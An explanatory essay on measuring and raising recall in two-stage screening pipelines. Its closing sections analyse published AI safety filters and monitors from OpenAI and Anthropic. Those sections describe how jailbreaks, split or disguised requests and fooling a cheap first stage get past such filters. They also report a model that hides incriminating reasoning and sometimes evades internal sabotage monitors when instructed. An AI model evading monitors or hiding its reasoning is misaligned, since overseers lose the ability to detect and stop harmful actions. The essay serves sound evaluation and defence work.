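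In the running example, suppose a random 1% of inputs goes to the later stage whether or not it passes the filter. Of these 10,000 inputs, the filter would have passed about 500 and discarded the other 9,500. The later stage then examines 59,500 inputs instead of 50,000, which raises the average cost per input from 6 units to 6.95 at the prices used earlier.

Unlike a single elusion sample, this check runs continuously, so it can reveal a new kind of target or a change in the inputs. It is slow when targets are rare. The filter misses 50 targets per million inputs, so a 1% sample of its discards contains half a target on average. The later stage finds 90% of the targets in the sample, so the team would need about 22 million inputs to collect ten misses.

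The later stage also makes mistakes, and these distort the recall estimate more when targets are rare. Suppose its false positive rate is only 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the example so far, and the team runs it on all 950,000 discards to count the misses. It flags 950 non-targets and 45 of the 50 real misses. Counting every flagged item as a miss gives 995 misses and a filter recall of 31%, when the true recall is 90%.

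Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't help much. If the team knows the false positive rate only to within 0.01 percentage points, that number could be off by 95, nearly twice the number of real misses. The rate may also differ on discards, which mostly look less like targets than the inputs the team used to measure it.

Someone has to read the flagged inputs instead. With a 1% bypass, there are only about ten per million inputs, so reading them takes little time. Misses confirmed by both the later stage and a reader are trustworthy, but this method has its own recall ceiling because nobody reads what the later stage rejects. The five targets that both stages miss therefore go uncounted. This matters to a team that wants the pipeline's recall on all real targets, but not to one that wants to know how many targets the pipeline loses because of the filter, since the later stage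 would have missed those five anyway.

### Planted targets

A team can get around the rarity of targets by adding known targets to the ordinary inputs and counting how many pass. If 270 of 300 planted targets pass, the filter's recall on targets like those is between about 86% and 93%. An equally precise estimate from random inputs would take the roughly 600,000 labels mentioned earlier. The planted inputs must look like ordinary ones to every part of the system, including any human reviewers, and the team has to remove them before anyone acts on the results.

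The weakness of planting targets is that the recall estimate depends on which targets are chosen. In the slices tested earlier, the filter caught 97% of short English targets but only 50% of those with disguised spelling. Planting only short English examples would give an estimate of 97%, and planting equal numbers from all four slices would give 77%. The true recall of 90% depends on how common each kind of target is, which the team does not know.

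The targets that passed the filter give a misleading picture of that mix, because the filter removed more of the difficult kinds. Planted targets can correct it. For each slice, the team divides the number of real targets that passed by the recall it measured with planted ones:

| Slice | Real targets that passed | Recall on planted targets | Estimated real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 291 | 97% | 300 |
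| Long, in English | 108 | 90% | 120 |
| Other languages | 36 | 72% | 50 |
| Disguised spelling | 15 | 50% | 30 |

This recovers the total of 500 targets, of which the filter passed 450. The calculation is inverse-probability weighting again, with the filter's recall as the probability of selection. It works only if the planted targets in each slice are as hard to detect as the real ones. The table also omits any kind of target that nobody thought to plant, so planted targets cannot replace even a small random sample.

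### Bounding the loss without labels

Search engineers have thousands of queries, and for most of them nobody has labelled which documents are relevant. In *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments*, Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat compare a filtered ranking with the one the full system would produce if it ranked every document. They then calculate the largest loss in quality the filter could have caused, over all possible sets of relevant documents.

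Their example uses a score called rank-biased precision, in which a relevant document at rank i earns 0.2 × 0.8ⁱ⁻¹. The filter removes the documents at ranks 4, 7 and 12 of the full ranking. The loss is greatest if those three are the only relevant documents, because the filtered ranking then scores zero. The full ranking would score

0.2 × (0.8³ + 0.8⁶ + 0.8¹¹) = 0.172

so the filter cannot have cost more than that within the ranks shown. (The paper gives 0.176, because it counts the third document as rank 11.) If the filter keeps every document near the top of the full ranking, the bound is close to zero.

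Clarke and colleagues checked whether the bound predicts real losses by testing 31 filters on 50 labeled queries. Each filter passed between 20 and 10,000 documents to a ranking system that was one of the best entries in a public competition. Filters with a larger bound nearly always gave worse results. The rank correlation between the bound and average precision, a common measure of search quality, was −0.93.

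They then applied the method to thousands of unlabelled queries. Filters that required every word of the query were fast but lost too much. A term-matching search that skips documents unlikely to reach the top balanced speed and loss better. The bound can also be computed for each query, so engineers can find the queries on which a filter does worst.

The comparison treats the full system's ranking as the best result available, so if that system ranks a relevant document very low, losing the document barely changes the bound. The method is simple to apply only with scores that ignore how many relevant documents exist in the whole collection, which excludes recall and NDCG. It suits web search, where users look at a few results, much better than legal review, where the goal is to find every relevant document.

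Another weakness appears when targets are rare. In the running example, the equivalent bound counts a discarded input as a possible loss whenever the later stage would flag it. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 995 possible losses, against 450 targets that passed, so someone again has to read the flagged inputs to learn anything useful.

### Test sets built from what the filter flagged

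A team often builds its test set from targets it has already found. In the running example, these targets all passed the filter, so the filter's measured recall is 100% no matter how many other targets it dropped. The web documents in the blocklist's test set, described earlier, had this flaw.

Such a test set can also lead a team to choose the worse of two filters. Suppose a new filter passes 440 of the 450 targets that the old one passed, plus 40 of the 50 that the old one dropped:

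| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on targets that the old filter passed | 100% | 97.8% |
| Recall on all 500 targets | 90% | 96% |

The new filter would catch 40 of the 50 targets the old filter misses and miss ten that the old filter catches, reducing the total misses from 50 to 20. However, the test counts only the ten new misses and leaves out the 40 new catches.

Search researchers have long worked with a milder form of this problem. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues write that most modern test collections are built by pooling, in which people judge only a sample of the documents and treat the rest as irrelevant. The sample usually consists of the top results from several search systems. A new system that finds relevant documents outside the pool gets no credit for them. Clarke and colleagues list two alternatives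 to treating unjudged documents as irrelevant, which are leaving them out of the ranking and reporting the range of scores they could produce, but note that all three approaches have drawbacks.

To choose between two filters, the team can label the inputs that one passes and the other drops. If each filter passes 50,000 inputs and 30,000 of these pass both, then 20,000 pass only the old filter and 20,000 pass only the new one. Here the first group contains 10 targets and the second 40, so the new filter finds 30 more. Labelling a random sample from each group would give an estimate with less work. The comparison shows which filter is better but doesn't give the recall of either, because it leaves out the ten targets that both filters drop.

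## Finding the stage that loses targets and raising the ceiling

A team whose pipeline misses too many targets has to decide which stage to improve. It can take a set of labelled targets collected without the filter's help, run both stages on all of them, and record what each stage does. This costs little, because the later stage runs only on the targets and not on the whole collection. In the running example, with independent misses, the 500 targets divide like this:

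| | Later stage finds it | Later stage misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes it | 405 | 45 |
| Filter drops it | 45 | 5 |

If the team assigns each miss to the stage that dropped it, the filter is responsible for 50 and the later stage for 45. But the later stage would also miss five of the 50 targets the filter dropped, so perfecting either stage alone would recover 45 targets. Recovering the last five requires improving both stages.

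The bottom-right cell can be much larger when the stages tend to miss the same targets. If the later stage would miss 30 of the 50 targets that the filter drops, a perfect filter would recover only 20. A team that counted only where each target was lost would expect to recover more than twice as many.

In ranked search, the equivalent test is the perfect-reranker score described earlier. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* recommends measuring first-stage recall before anything else, and comparing rerankers only where the ceiling is high enough for their results to differ.

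Both tests measure the filter at one threshold. To see how a looser threshold would affect recall, the team can plot the recall ceiling and the pipeline's actual recall against the number of inputs the filter passes on. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire a new research project, includes this plot for six language models with 20 to 160 candidates.

If both lines are still rising, passing on more inputs will help. If only the ceiling rises, the later stage is failing to find the extra targets it receives. If the ceiling levels off well below 100%, the remaining misses are mostly systematic, and the team needs a different filter.

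### Should the filter pass on as much as possible?

Search engineers often tune the first stage for recall alone and rely on the reranker to put relevant documents first. *Stochastic Retrieval-Conditioned Reranking* (Zamani, Bendersky and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can fail when the reranker is imperfect. With a perfect reranker it would be harmless, because extending the candidate list never removes relevant documents.

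Suppose the first stage passes on N documents, of which n are relevant. A perfect reranker that must return k results fills them all with relevant documents as long as n is at least k, however many irrelevant ones it also receives. Zamani and colleagues model an imperfect reranker as one that picks documents at random with unequal weights. Each relevant document has weight 1 − ε and each irrelevant one has weight ε, where ε is the reranker's error rate. (They allow a different rate for each group.) The chance that its top pick is relevant is the relevant documents' share of the total weight:

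n(1 − ε) / (n(1 − ε) + (N − n)ε)

Irrelevant documents appear only in the denominator, so each additional one lowers the chance. Here is what the formula gives for a query whose relevant documents are spread thinly down the list:

| Documents passed on | Relevant ones among them | Top pick relevant, ε = 5% | Top pick relevant, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 77% | 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 55% | 98% |
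| 1,000 | 10 | 16% | 91% |

Passing on 1,000 documents instead of 20 more than triples the number of relevant documents that reach the reranker, but the less accurate reranker then puts an irrelevant one first most of the time. The model probably overestimates how often this happens with long lists, because it assumes that an irrelevant document at rank 900 is as likely to get a high score from the reranker as one at rank 15.

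*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in practice. As the rerankers of the time scored more documents, the results first improved and then got worse, and the rerankers sometimes gave high scores to documents with no visible connection to the query. *BRIGHT+* (2025) reports a similar decline for MiniLM, a small reranker, when the candidate list grew from 10 to 100.

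Stronger rerankers cope better, but how much they gain from a longer list also depends on the first stage. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* includes results for 50 and 100 candidates on 43 web queries:

| First stage | Reranker | Ceiling at 50 → 100 | Ranking quality (NDCG) at 50 → 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | GPT-4o | 38.9% → 49.7% | 0.704 → 0.745 |
| Keyword index | RankZephyr | 38.9% → 49.7% | 0.670 → 0.714 |
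| Embedding model | GPT-4o | 50.6% → 61.0% | 0.792 → 0.775 |
| Embedding model | RankZephyr | 50.6% → 61.0% | 0.771 → 0.763 |

The ceiling rose by about ten points in every case, but the final ranking improved only when the first stage was the weaker one. The embedding model's top 50 already contained enough good documents to fill the first page. The declines were small, and on a second set of 54 queries the same two pipelines barely changed.

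Results for newer models are mixed too. Rathee and colleagues tested the recent TFRank rerankers on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions whose answers take reasoning to recognise. Doubling the list from 50 to 100 candidates raised the average NDCG of the four-billion-parameter version from 0.217 to 0.230 but left the smallest version at 0.165. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that its reranker's gains levelled off, and sometimes reversed, beyond 30 documents on one set of questions and 40 on another. The paper suggests that too many documents in one prompt may degrade the model's judgement.

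That problem has a different cause from the one in the formula, and splitting the list can avoid it. *ScholarCatalyst* runs a tournament in which a language model ranks batches of at most 20 papers and the best four from each batch advance. With 160 candidates, this takes 11 calls to the model. Each round is also a filter with its own ceiling, since a batch with five good papers must lose one. The most recent model in the comparison, Claude Fable 5.1, gave the best results.

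### Choosing a different depth for each query

If long lists help some queries and harm others, the length should ideally be chosen for each query. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured the potential gain. They had a language model grade the results for 1,000 web queries, then reranked each query's keyword results to many depths, up to 1,000 documents. Results for some queries kept improving as the list grew. Others peaked early, and some ended up worse than the original keyword ranking.

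Using the best depth for each query improved ranking quality by more than 7% over a fixed depth of 1,000 documents, and the average depth was a fifth as large. That gain is an upper limit, because Huo and colleagues picked each depth after seeing the results. When the first stage was a stronger search model, the best depth averaged only about 20 documents.

Predicting the depth in advance is much harder. Huo and colleagues tried 11 standard measures of query difficulty, and the best needed an average depth of 511 to match the quality of reranking 1,000 results. Their own measure, a language model's grades for the first ten results, needed an average of 331. The method saves money only if grading those ten results costs less than reranking the roughly 670 it avoids.

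Zamani and colleagues found a similar gap between cutoffs chosen in hindsight and predicted cutoffs. On three test collections, cutting each list at its ideal point improved NDCG by about 11% over reranking 1,000 documents. When they trained the reranker together with a model that predicts the cutoff, the gain was 1% to 3.5%. When they trained the cutoff model separately, the results were worse than with no cutoff.

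These findings concern systems that return a short ranked list. When the later stage judges each input by itself, extra inputs do not compete with one another. If that stage can also flag any number of inputs, passing on as much as possible is sound advice, as long as the team can pay for the computation and someone can check the extra flags. If the number of flags is limited, the team must tighten the later stage's threshold to stay within the limit, and that loses targets.

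Computation can also grow faster than the length of the list. A language model that ranks documents in overlapping windows reads some of them twice. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) gives a calculated average of 1.6 reads per document for a list of 50, with windows of 20 documents and steps of 10.

### What each remedy does to the ceiling

Better prompts, a larger reranker or a better-chosen list length can bring a pipeline closer to its ceiling, but none of them recovers a target that the filter has dropped. Four other remedies can:

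| Remedy | Effect on the recall ceiling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Union of unlike filters | Rises to the share of targets that at least one filter passes | A second filter on every input, and more inputs for the later stage |
| Adaptive retrieval | No longer depends on the first stage alone | A stored collection with links between similar items |
| Retraining the filter on its misses | Rises for targets that resemble those misses | Finding and labelling misses |
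| A cheaper later stage | Rises only if the team uses the savings to loosen or replace the filter | Engineering, and sometimes a little accuracy |

### Combining unlike filters

The simplest way to raise the ceiling is to run two filters and pass on whatever either one accepts. The pair then drops a target only if both filters drop it. For filters with recall r₁ and r₂, the recall of the union lies between

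max(r₁, r₂) and min(1, r₁ + r₂)

and equals 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) if their misses are independent.

Suppose the team adds a second filter with 80% recall to the existing one with 90%, and each passes 5% of inputs. If their misses are independent, the second filter finds 40 of the 50 targets the first one drops, so the ceiling rises to 98%. If the second filter drops the same 50 targets and another 50, the ceiling stays at 90%.

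The assumption that filters miss targets independently becomes less realistic as the number of filters grows. Three filters with 90% recall and independent misses would together reach 99.9%. But if 3% of targets are so unusual that every filter misses them, two filters reach 96.5% and three reach just under 97%, and adding more filters that work the same way won't find that 3%.

Adding a filter also sends more inputs to the later stage, so the fair comparison is with a looser threshold on the original filter. If the two filters pass non-targets independently, together they pass about 9.75% of all inputs. In the earlier test on four slices, the first filter alone found 471 targets when it passed 10% of inputs. The second filter is therefore worth adding only if it finds more than about 21 of the 50 targets that the first filter misses at its original threshold.

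A second filter helps by catching targets the first one misses, and its overall recall may not show how well it does that. The first filter missed 29 targets that were in other languages or had disguised spelling. A narrow filter that looks only for those two things might find 24 of them while passing 1% of inputs, even though it would look useless if tested alone on all 500 targets. Together, the two filters would find 474 targets, three more than the first filter with a looser threshold. At the prices used earlier, and with the second filter costing as much as the first, using both would cost about 8 units per input, compared with 11 for the looser threshold.

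Keyword search and embeddings are an obvious pair to combine, since keyword search fails on synonyms and embeddings fail on unfamiliar subjects. But a higher ceiling doesn't guarantee better results. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* added text-based search to a system that recommends products from users' past behaviour. Recall rose on beauty products, but the final ranking did not improve. As described earlier, the rerankers made little use of the relevant products they already received.

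How a team merges two filters' lists also affects recall. Many search engines score each document by its ranks in both lists and keep a fixed number of the best. This can drop a relevant document that is near the bottom of one list and absent from the other, so recall may fall below that of the better filter. A union keeps every document from both lists, so its recall is at least as high as the better filter's.

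### Adaptive retrieval

Unlike a union, which fixes the candidates before the later stage starts, adaptive retrieval uses that stage's early results to decide what else to fetch. It relies on the tendency of documents that answer the same question to resemble one another, even when they don't resemble the question.

Rathee and colleagues tested a version from 2022 called graph-based adaptive reranking, or GAR. Before any search takes place, the system links each document to the 16 most similar ones in the collection. For each query, it then works as follows:

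1. The first stage produces its usual ranked list, and the reranker scores the top 16 documents.
2. The system puts the linked neighbours of those documents on a waiting list. Each neighbour temporarily takes the score of the document that led to it.
3. The reranker scores the 16 highest documents on the waiting list, and their neighbours join the list in turn.
4. The reranker scores the next 16 documents from the original list.
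5. The system alternates between the two lists until the reranker has scored a fixed number of documents, such as 100, and then sorts them all by score.

The reranker scores no more documents than before, because the neighbours replace documents lower down the original list. Looking up the links added only three or four milliseconds per 100 documents in the original tests of GAR.

For the question about insects and light mentioned earlier, the keyword index had found none of the relevant documents, yet all of them were direct neighbours of documents it had found. On the whole BRIGHT benchmark, with 100 documents scored, the gain depended on the reranker:

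| Reranker | NDCG without GAR | NDCG with GAR |
|---|---|---|
| TFRank, 8 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.265 |
| TFRank, 4 billion | 0.230 | 0.254 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 0.208 | 0.228 |
| MonoT5, 3 billion | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| RankLLaMA, 7 billion | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Rank1, 0.5 billion | 0.078 | 0.070 |

The keyword index alone scored 0.126. GAR improved results for rerankers that clearly beat that score, but it didn't help the others and sometimes made them worse. Rathee and colleagues explain that a poor reranker gives high scores to irrelevant documents, so the system fetches more like them. GAR helped a good reranker more than doubling its size did, since the four-billion-parameter TFRank with GAR beat the eight-billion-parameter version without it.

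Adding more links per document usually lowered recall. A document's neighbours all share its score, so the neighbours of one or two top documents can fill a whole batch, whether or not they are relevant.

Kim and colleagues got worse results on the same benchmark. They added a simple form of neighbour fetching to two existing rerankers, and average NDCG fell from 0.131 to 0.098 for one and from 0.191 to 0.133 for the other. Recall fell below that of the keyword index alone. Before the change, the second reranker clearly beat the index, which scored 0.145, so a weak reranker cannot be the whole explanation. Their rerankers order a list of documents instead of scoring each one, and their links come from an embedding model instead of shared words. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

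Kim and colleagues suspect that the neighbours drift away from the information needed to answer the question. Their system, REPAIR, has the reranker write out the steps needed to answer the question, then picks one step and keeps only the candidates most similar to it. A step scores well if the top documents don't yet cover it and if the ranking it implies agrees with the reranker's earlier choices. For a question about what causes mental tiredness, a version without these scores picked a step about types of fatigue and missed the relevant document. The full system picked the step about physical mechanisms and ranked that document first.

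REPAIR raised NDCG from 0.202 to 0.247 while adding about 2% to its reranker's computation for each group of documents. Removing the scores it uses to choose a step reduced recall in the top 100 from 45.3% to 38.9% and eliminated the gain in NDCG.

### Where the gain comes from

*Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* adapts the method to language models that rank 20 documents at a time. The model ranks the first 20, and the best ten go into the next call with ten new documents. The new documents come alternately from the neighbours of the documents just ranked and from the original list, starting with the neighbours. Scoring 50 documents takes four calls, the same as without the neighbours, and looking up the neighbours adds 0.02% to the running time.

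The experiments tried links based on shared words and links based on an embedding model. These are the results for RankZephyr on the 43 web queries, with 50 documents scored:

| First stage | Links between documents | Recall among the 50 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index | None | 38.9% | 0.670 |
| Keyword index | Shared words | 43.0% | 0.705 |
| Keyword index | Embedding model | 48.1% | 0.747 |
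| Embedding model | None | 50.6% | 0.771 |
| Embedding model | Embedding model | 55.2% | 0.800 |

Embedding links helped the keyword index about twice as much as word-based links did. Much of that gain therefore comes from adding a second kind of similarity, as happens when two retrievers' results are combined in a union. Replacing the keyword index with the embedding model worked even better. A team with the resources to do this should start with the embedding model and add adaptive retrieval to it. If an old keyword index can't be replaced, adding embedding links to it can provide most of the same benefit.

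Adaptive retrieval can also lose targets. Of the 50 documents in these tests, 20 are neighbours, so documents 31 to 50 of the original list get a score only if they are neighbours too. On another set of queries, RankZephyr's recall fell from 27.4% to 25.6% when word-based links supplemented the embedding model.

Adaptive retrieval is not bound by the first stage's recall ceiling because it keeps the whole collection and can retrieve a discarded document once the reranker has found a similar one. Its recall is instead limited to the share of targets it can reach through links between similar documents before its budget runs out. It still misses relevant documents that resemble nothing the reranker scores highly. It also can't recover discarded targets if the system deletes them or has no time to return to them.

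### Retraining the filter on its misses

If the filter learns from examples, the team can use the sampling methods described earlier to collect targets it dropped, add them to the original training data, retrain the filter and set a new threshold. Viola and Jones used a similar method with non-targets, training each stage of their face detector on the false detections of the stages before it.

False detections are easy to collect because the pipeline produces them constantly, but misses are rare. The random 1% bypass described earlier needs about 22 million inputs to find ten misses, and ten is far too few to train on. The team will usually need to write, translate or generate many more targets like those ten.

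Retraining can also look better than it is if the team finds misses by running the later stage on discards, because this finds only the targets that the later stage recognises. The retrained filter may then pass more of these targets, which raises the pipeline's recall, but the added training examples include none of the targets that both stages miss.

The retrained filter may also lose targets it used to find. Suppose that, at the same pass-through rate, it now finds 26 of the 30 targets with disguised spelling instead of 15, but only 285 of the 300 short English ones instead of 291. That is eleven more of the first kind and six fewer of the second, for a net gain of five. A test on disguised spelling alone would not show the loss.

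The LIMIT experiments showed that a model can do well on the queries it trains on and still do badly on similar new ones. A team that tests a retrained filter on the same misses used to train it could therefore see a large improvement that does not extend to new targets. The team should keep some misses out of training, preferably from a different source, and test the filter on those. If recall on them does not improve, the team probably needs a different kind of filter.

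### Making the later stage cheaper

A filter is strict because the later stage uses many resources per input. If engineers cut that use in the running example from 100 units to 20, the filter can pass 25% of inputs instead of 5% within the same budget.

If scores are bell-shaped, that raises the recall ceiling from 90% to nearly 99%, and the pipeline's recall from 81% to about 89%. If the later stage's false positive rate stays at 1%, it would also flag about 2,500 non-targets instead of 496. Systematic misses would reduce the gain in recall.

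A pipeline can save time and memory by doing part of the later stage's work in advance. *DoPR* (2026) replaces the text of each document with a compressed form that a language-model reranker can reuse for every query. Tested with a small Llama model, it kept 97.5% of the average ranking quality of the version that reads full documents. It saved the most time and memory on long documents. This suits a search engine, which scores the same documents repeatedly, but it would help much less in a pipeline that examines each input only once.

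Faster hardware can let a pipeline drop a filter, as it has in protein search. The standard version of MMseqs2, a widely used search program, first checks whether two proteins share short, similar stretches, and discards most pairs that do not. Distant relatives may have no such stretches left, so this step can lose them. In 2025, Kallenborn and colleagues released MMseqs2-GPU, a version for graphics processors that omits this check. It aligns the query with every sequence in the database without allowing gaps, then passes the best matches to the full alignment, which allows them.

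On ordinary processors, such a thorough first stage would be too slow for large databases. Kallenborn and colleagues report that their version searches for a single protein about six times as fast as methods running on 128 processor cores. The new first stage no longer rules out a protein because it lacks a short match, but it can still drop relatives whose similarity becomes clear only when the alignment allows gaps.

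## Building a two-stage safety filter for model outputs

A safety filter for a language model is also a screening pipeline. Its inputs are users' messages and the model's replies, and its targets are the few that would help someone cause serious harm. When it misses one, a dangerous answer can reach the user. Three AI developers have published two-stage designs, and they differ in almost every choice:

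| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| What the filter reads | User messages, tool calls and replies | Each message together with its reply | User input only |
| First stage | Topic classifier | Activation probe | Activation probe |
| What it escalates | Anything about biology | Exchanges that look harmful | Inputs with middling scores |
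| Later stage | Reasoning model | Fine-tuned language model | General language model with written instructions |
| Final decision | Reasoning model alone | Weighted average of both scores | Probe at extreme scores, language model in between |

(An exchange is a user's message and the model's reply, which the filter judges as one unit.)

### OpenAI: escalating by topic

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the filter around ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the reply by category of biological threat, if any, and determines whether the user may see it. The reasoning model should block help with weapons and detailed laboratory help that could serve either medicine or an attack, but allow general scientific explanations.

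The system scans every user message, call to an outside tool and final reply in the agent's traffic. The topic classifier therefore has several chances to escalate a harmful conversation, much as Viola and Jones's detector has several chances to find a face.

OpenAI tested the two stages separately:

| Stage | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
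| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content and high-risk laboratory help | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The later stage's workload can be estimated from the topic classifier's precision. For every 100 pieces of biology content, the classifier escalates 96, along with about 34 pieces on other subjects. The escalation rate is therefore about 1.3 times biology's share of the traffic, no matter how little of that biology is dangerous. If 2% of the content concerns biology, the reasoning model reads 2.6% of all content. A topic filter is simple to build and to label data for, but its running cost depends on how much people such as students and doctors use the product for harmless biology.

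The two recall figures apply to different targets, so combining them gives only an illustration. If the targets were the same, the bounds for two standalone recalls would put the pipeline's recall between 0.80 and 0.84.

The 0.960 is recall on biology content, most of which is presumably harmless, measured against machine-made labels. Because of this label mismatch, recall on dangerous requests could be higher or lower. Such requests may be easier than average to recognise as biology, or much harder if the user disguises the subject.

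The 0.838 comes from a deliberately hard test set, which includes jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high and low risk. Biology experts labelled these examples by hand. Recall on more typical dangerous replies is probably higher. OpenAI gives no figure for the whole pipeline's recall on dangerous content.

The filter also sits behind a model that OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. Without any filter, the model answered safely on 87.9% of challenging prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and on 96.9% of an adversarial sample resembling ordinary traffic. The filter therefore has to catch the dangerous replies that this training failed to prevent. These may be harder to catch than a random sample of dangerous replies, because whatever got past the model's training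 may also help get past the monitors.

Outside testers attacked the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute had access to the reasoning monitor's written reasoning and to OpenAI's policy text, which ordinary attackers would not have. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks, single methods that work on most dangerous requests in a subject. All seven worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI then patched them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some of the layers but not all. These tests show that attacks could get through the system, but they do not measure its recall.

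### OpenAI's monitors for the model's own behaviour

Cunningham and colleagues quote the same description of a topic classifier from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI's 2026 system cards also describe monitoring for harmful model behaviour that no user asked for.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that OpenAI uses internally. The monitor reads an agent's transcript and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review the transcripts it rates 3 or 4. The monitor is the first stage and human review is the second, so the pipeline's recall ceiling is close to the monitor's recall at a rating of 3 or higher.

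On two sets of staged sabotage, the monitor had a recall of 100.0% and 99.1%. Other tests were harder:

| Transcripts | Monitor rates them 3 or higher | Monitor rates them 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real ones that staff rated 3 | 97.6% | not given |
| 63 real ones on the border of 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Traffic rated 3, with its category removed from the monitor's instructions | less than half | 95% |

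The last test imitates a new kind of misbehaviour that nobody has told the monitor to look for. With the threshold at 3, people would see less than half of it. Lowering the threshold to 2 would raise that to 95% but also give them more to read. OpenAI is instead developing extra stages that pick out unusual transcripts among those with lower ratings.

The 95% may be an overestimate. Since people mainly review transcripts that the monitor has rated highly, the labelled examples probably include few that the full monitor underrates.

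OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended this monitoring to all of the model's tool use for outside customers, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. Inside the company, the monitor alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI still uses classifiers to make jailbreaks harder.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a sign of better alignment, and its other tests also suggest an improvement. But the number of correct flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the monitor's recall, so a fall in either reduces it. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded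 on sabotage tasks. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from lower recall.

### Anthropic's first experiments with probes

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several first stages for a filter to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. They screened only prompts, not replies.

One of their probes gives every token a score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running average of these scores because a short dangerous passage would barely raise a simple average over a long prompt. At each token, the new average is half the token's score plus half the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest value the running average reaches. Prompts that score above a threshold go to a classifier as large as the model it protects, and the system treats the rest as harmless.

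They also tried small separate classifiers, and a version of the protected model with only its final layer retrained. The retrained layer was generally the more accurate first stage, but the probe did better when the whole filter could cost no more than 5% of running the large classifier on everything. The cost formula shows why:

| First stage | Its cost, as a share of the large classifier's | Inputs it can escalate within a 5% budget |
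|---|---|---|
| Probe with running average | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Next smallest | 2% | 3.0% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. A first stage that uses most of the compute budget can escalate very few outputs, however accurate it is.

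Both the probe and the retrained layer reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in accuracy. At some thresholds, the pipeline did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

Real attacks would be harder for the filter to catch than the ones in the test. The test included about 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, but they wrote them to attack a different system. These prompts were selected because a classifier had judged the replies harmful, so the test set is missing attacks that also fooled that classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the stronger model never checks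 it.

### Reading the message and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes two weaknesses in Anthropic's previous production design, which had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a longer text, so that the prompt classifier does not recognise it. An attacker can also have the model disguise its reply so that it looks harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt.

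Such disguises often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that combined both methods, and to 49% under another. Since the second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, attackers may be able to find disguises that reduce it even less.

Anthropic addressed this with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, with the prompt still in context. Requests split into pieces often become recognisable once the model starts to put them together.

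Cunningham and colleagues tested this single exchange classifier and then two staged versions. One uses a small language model as its first stage and a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as its later stage. The production version replaces the small model with an activation probe and keeps a Haiku 4.5 classifier as the later stage.

| System | Compute (previous design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries |
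|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

### Where the savings came from

Let the larger language model cost 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third of that and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the average exchange costs

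0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%, a share similar to that of HMMER's first filter.

The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the production version uses about 0.055 units of compute. That is roughly one-eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table. Removing the first language model's compute reduces the total by a factor of 4.3, and the lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

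Staging contributed less to the earlier 5.4-fold drop, from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the updated later-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including staging. A team that wants a filter that uses less compute may gain more from a more efficient classifier than from adding a language model in front of the old one.

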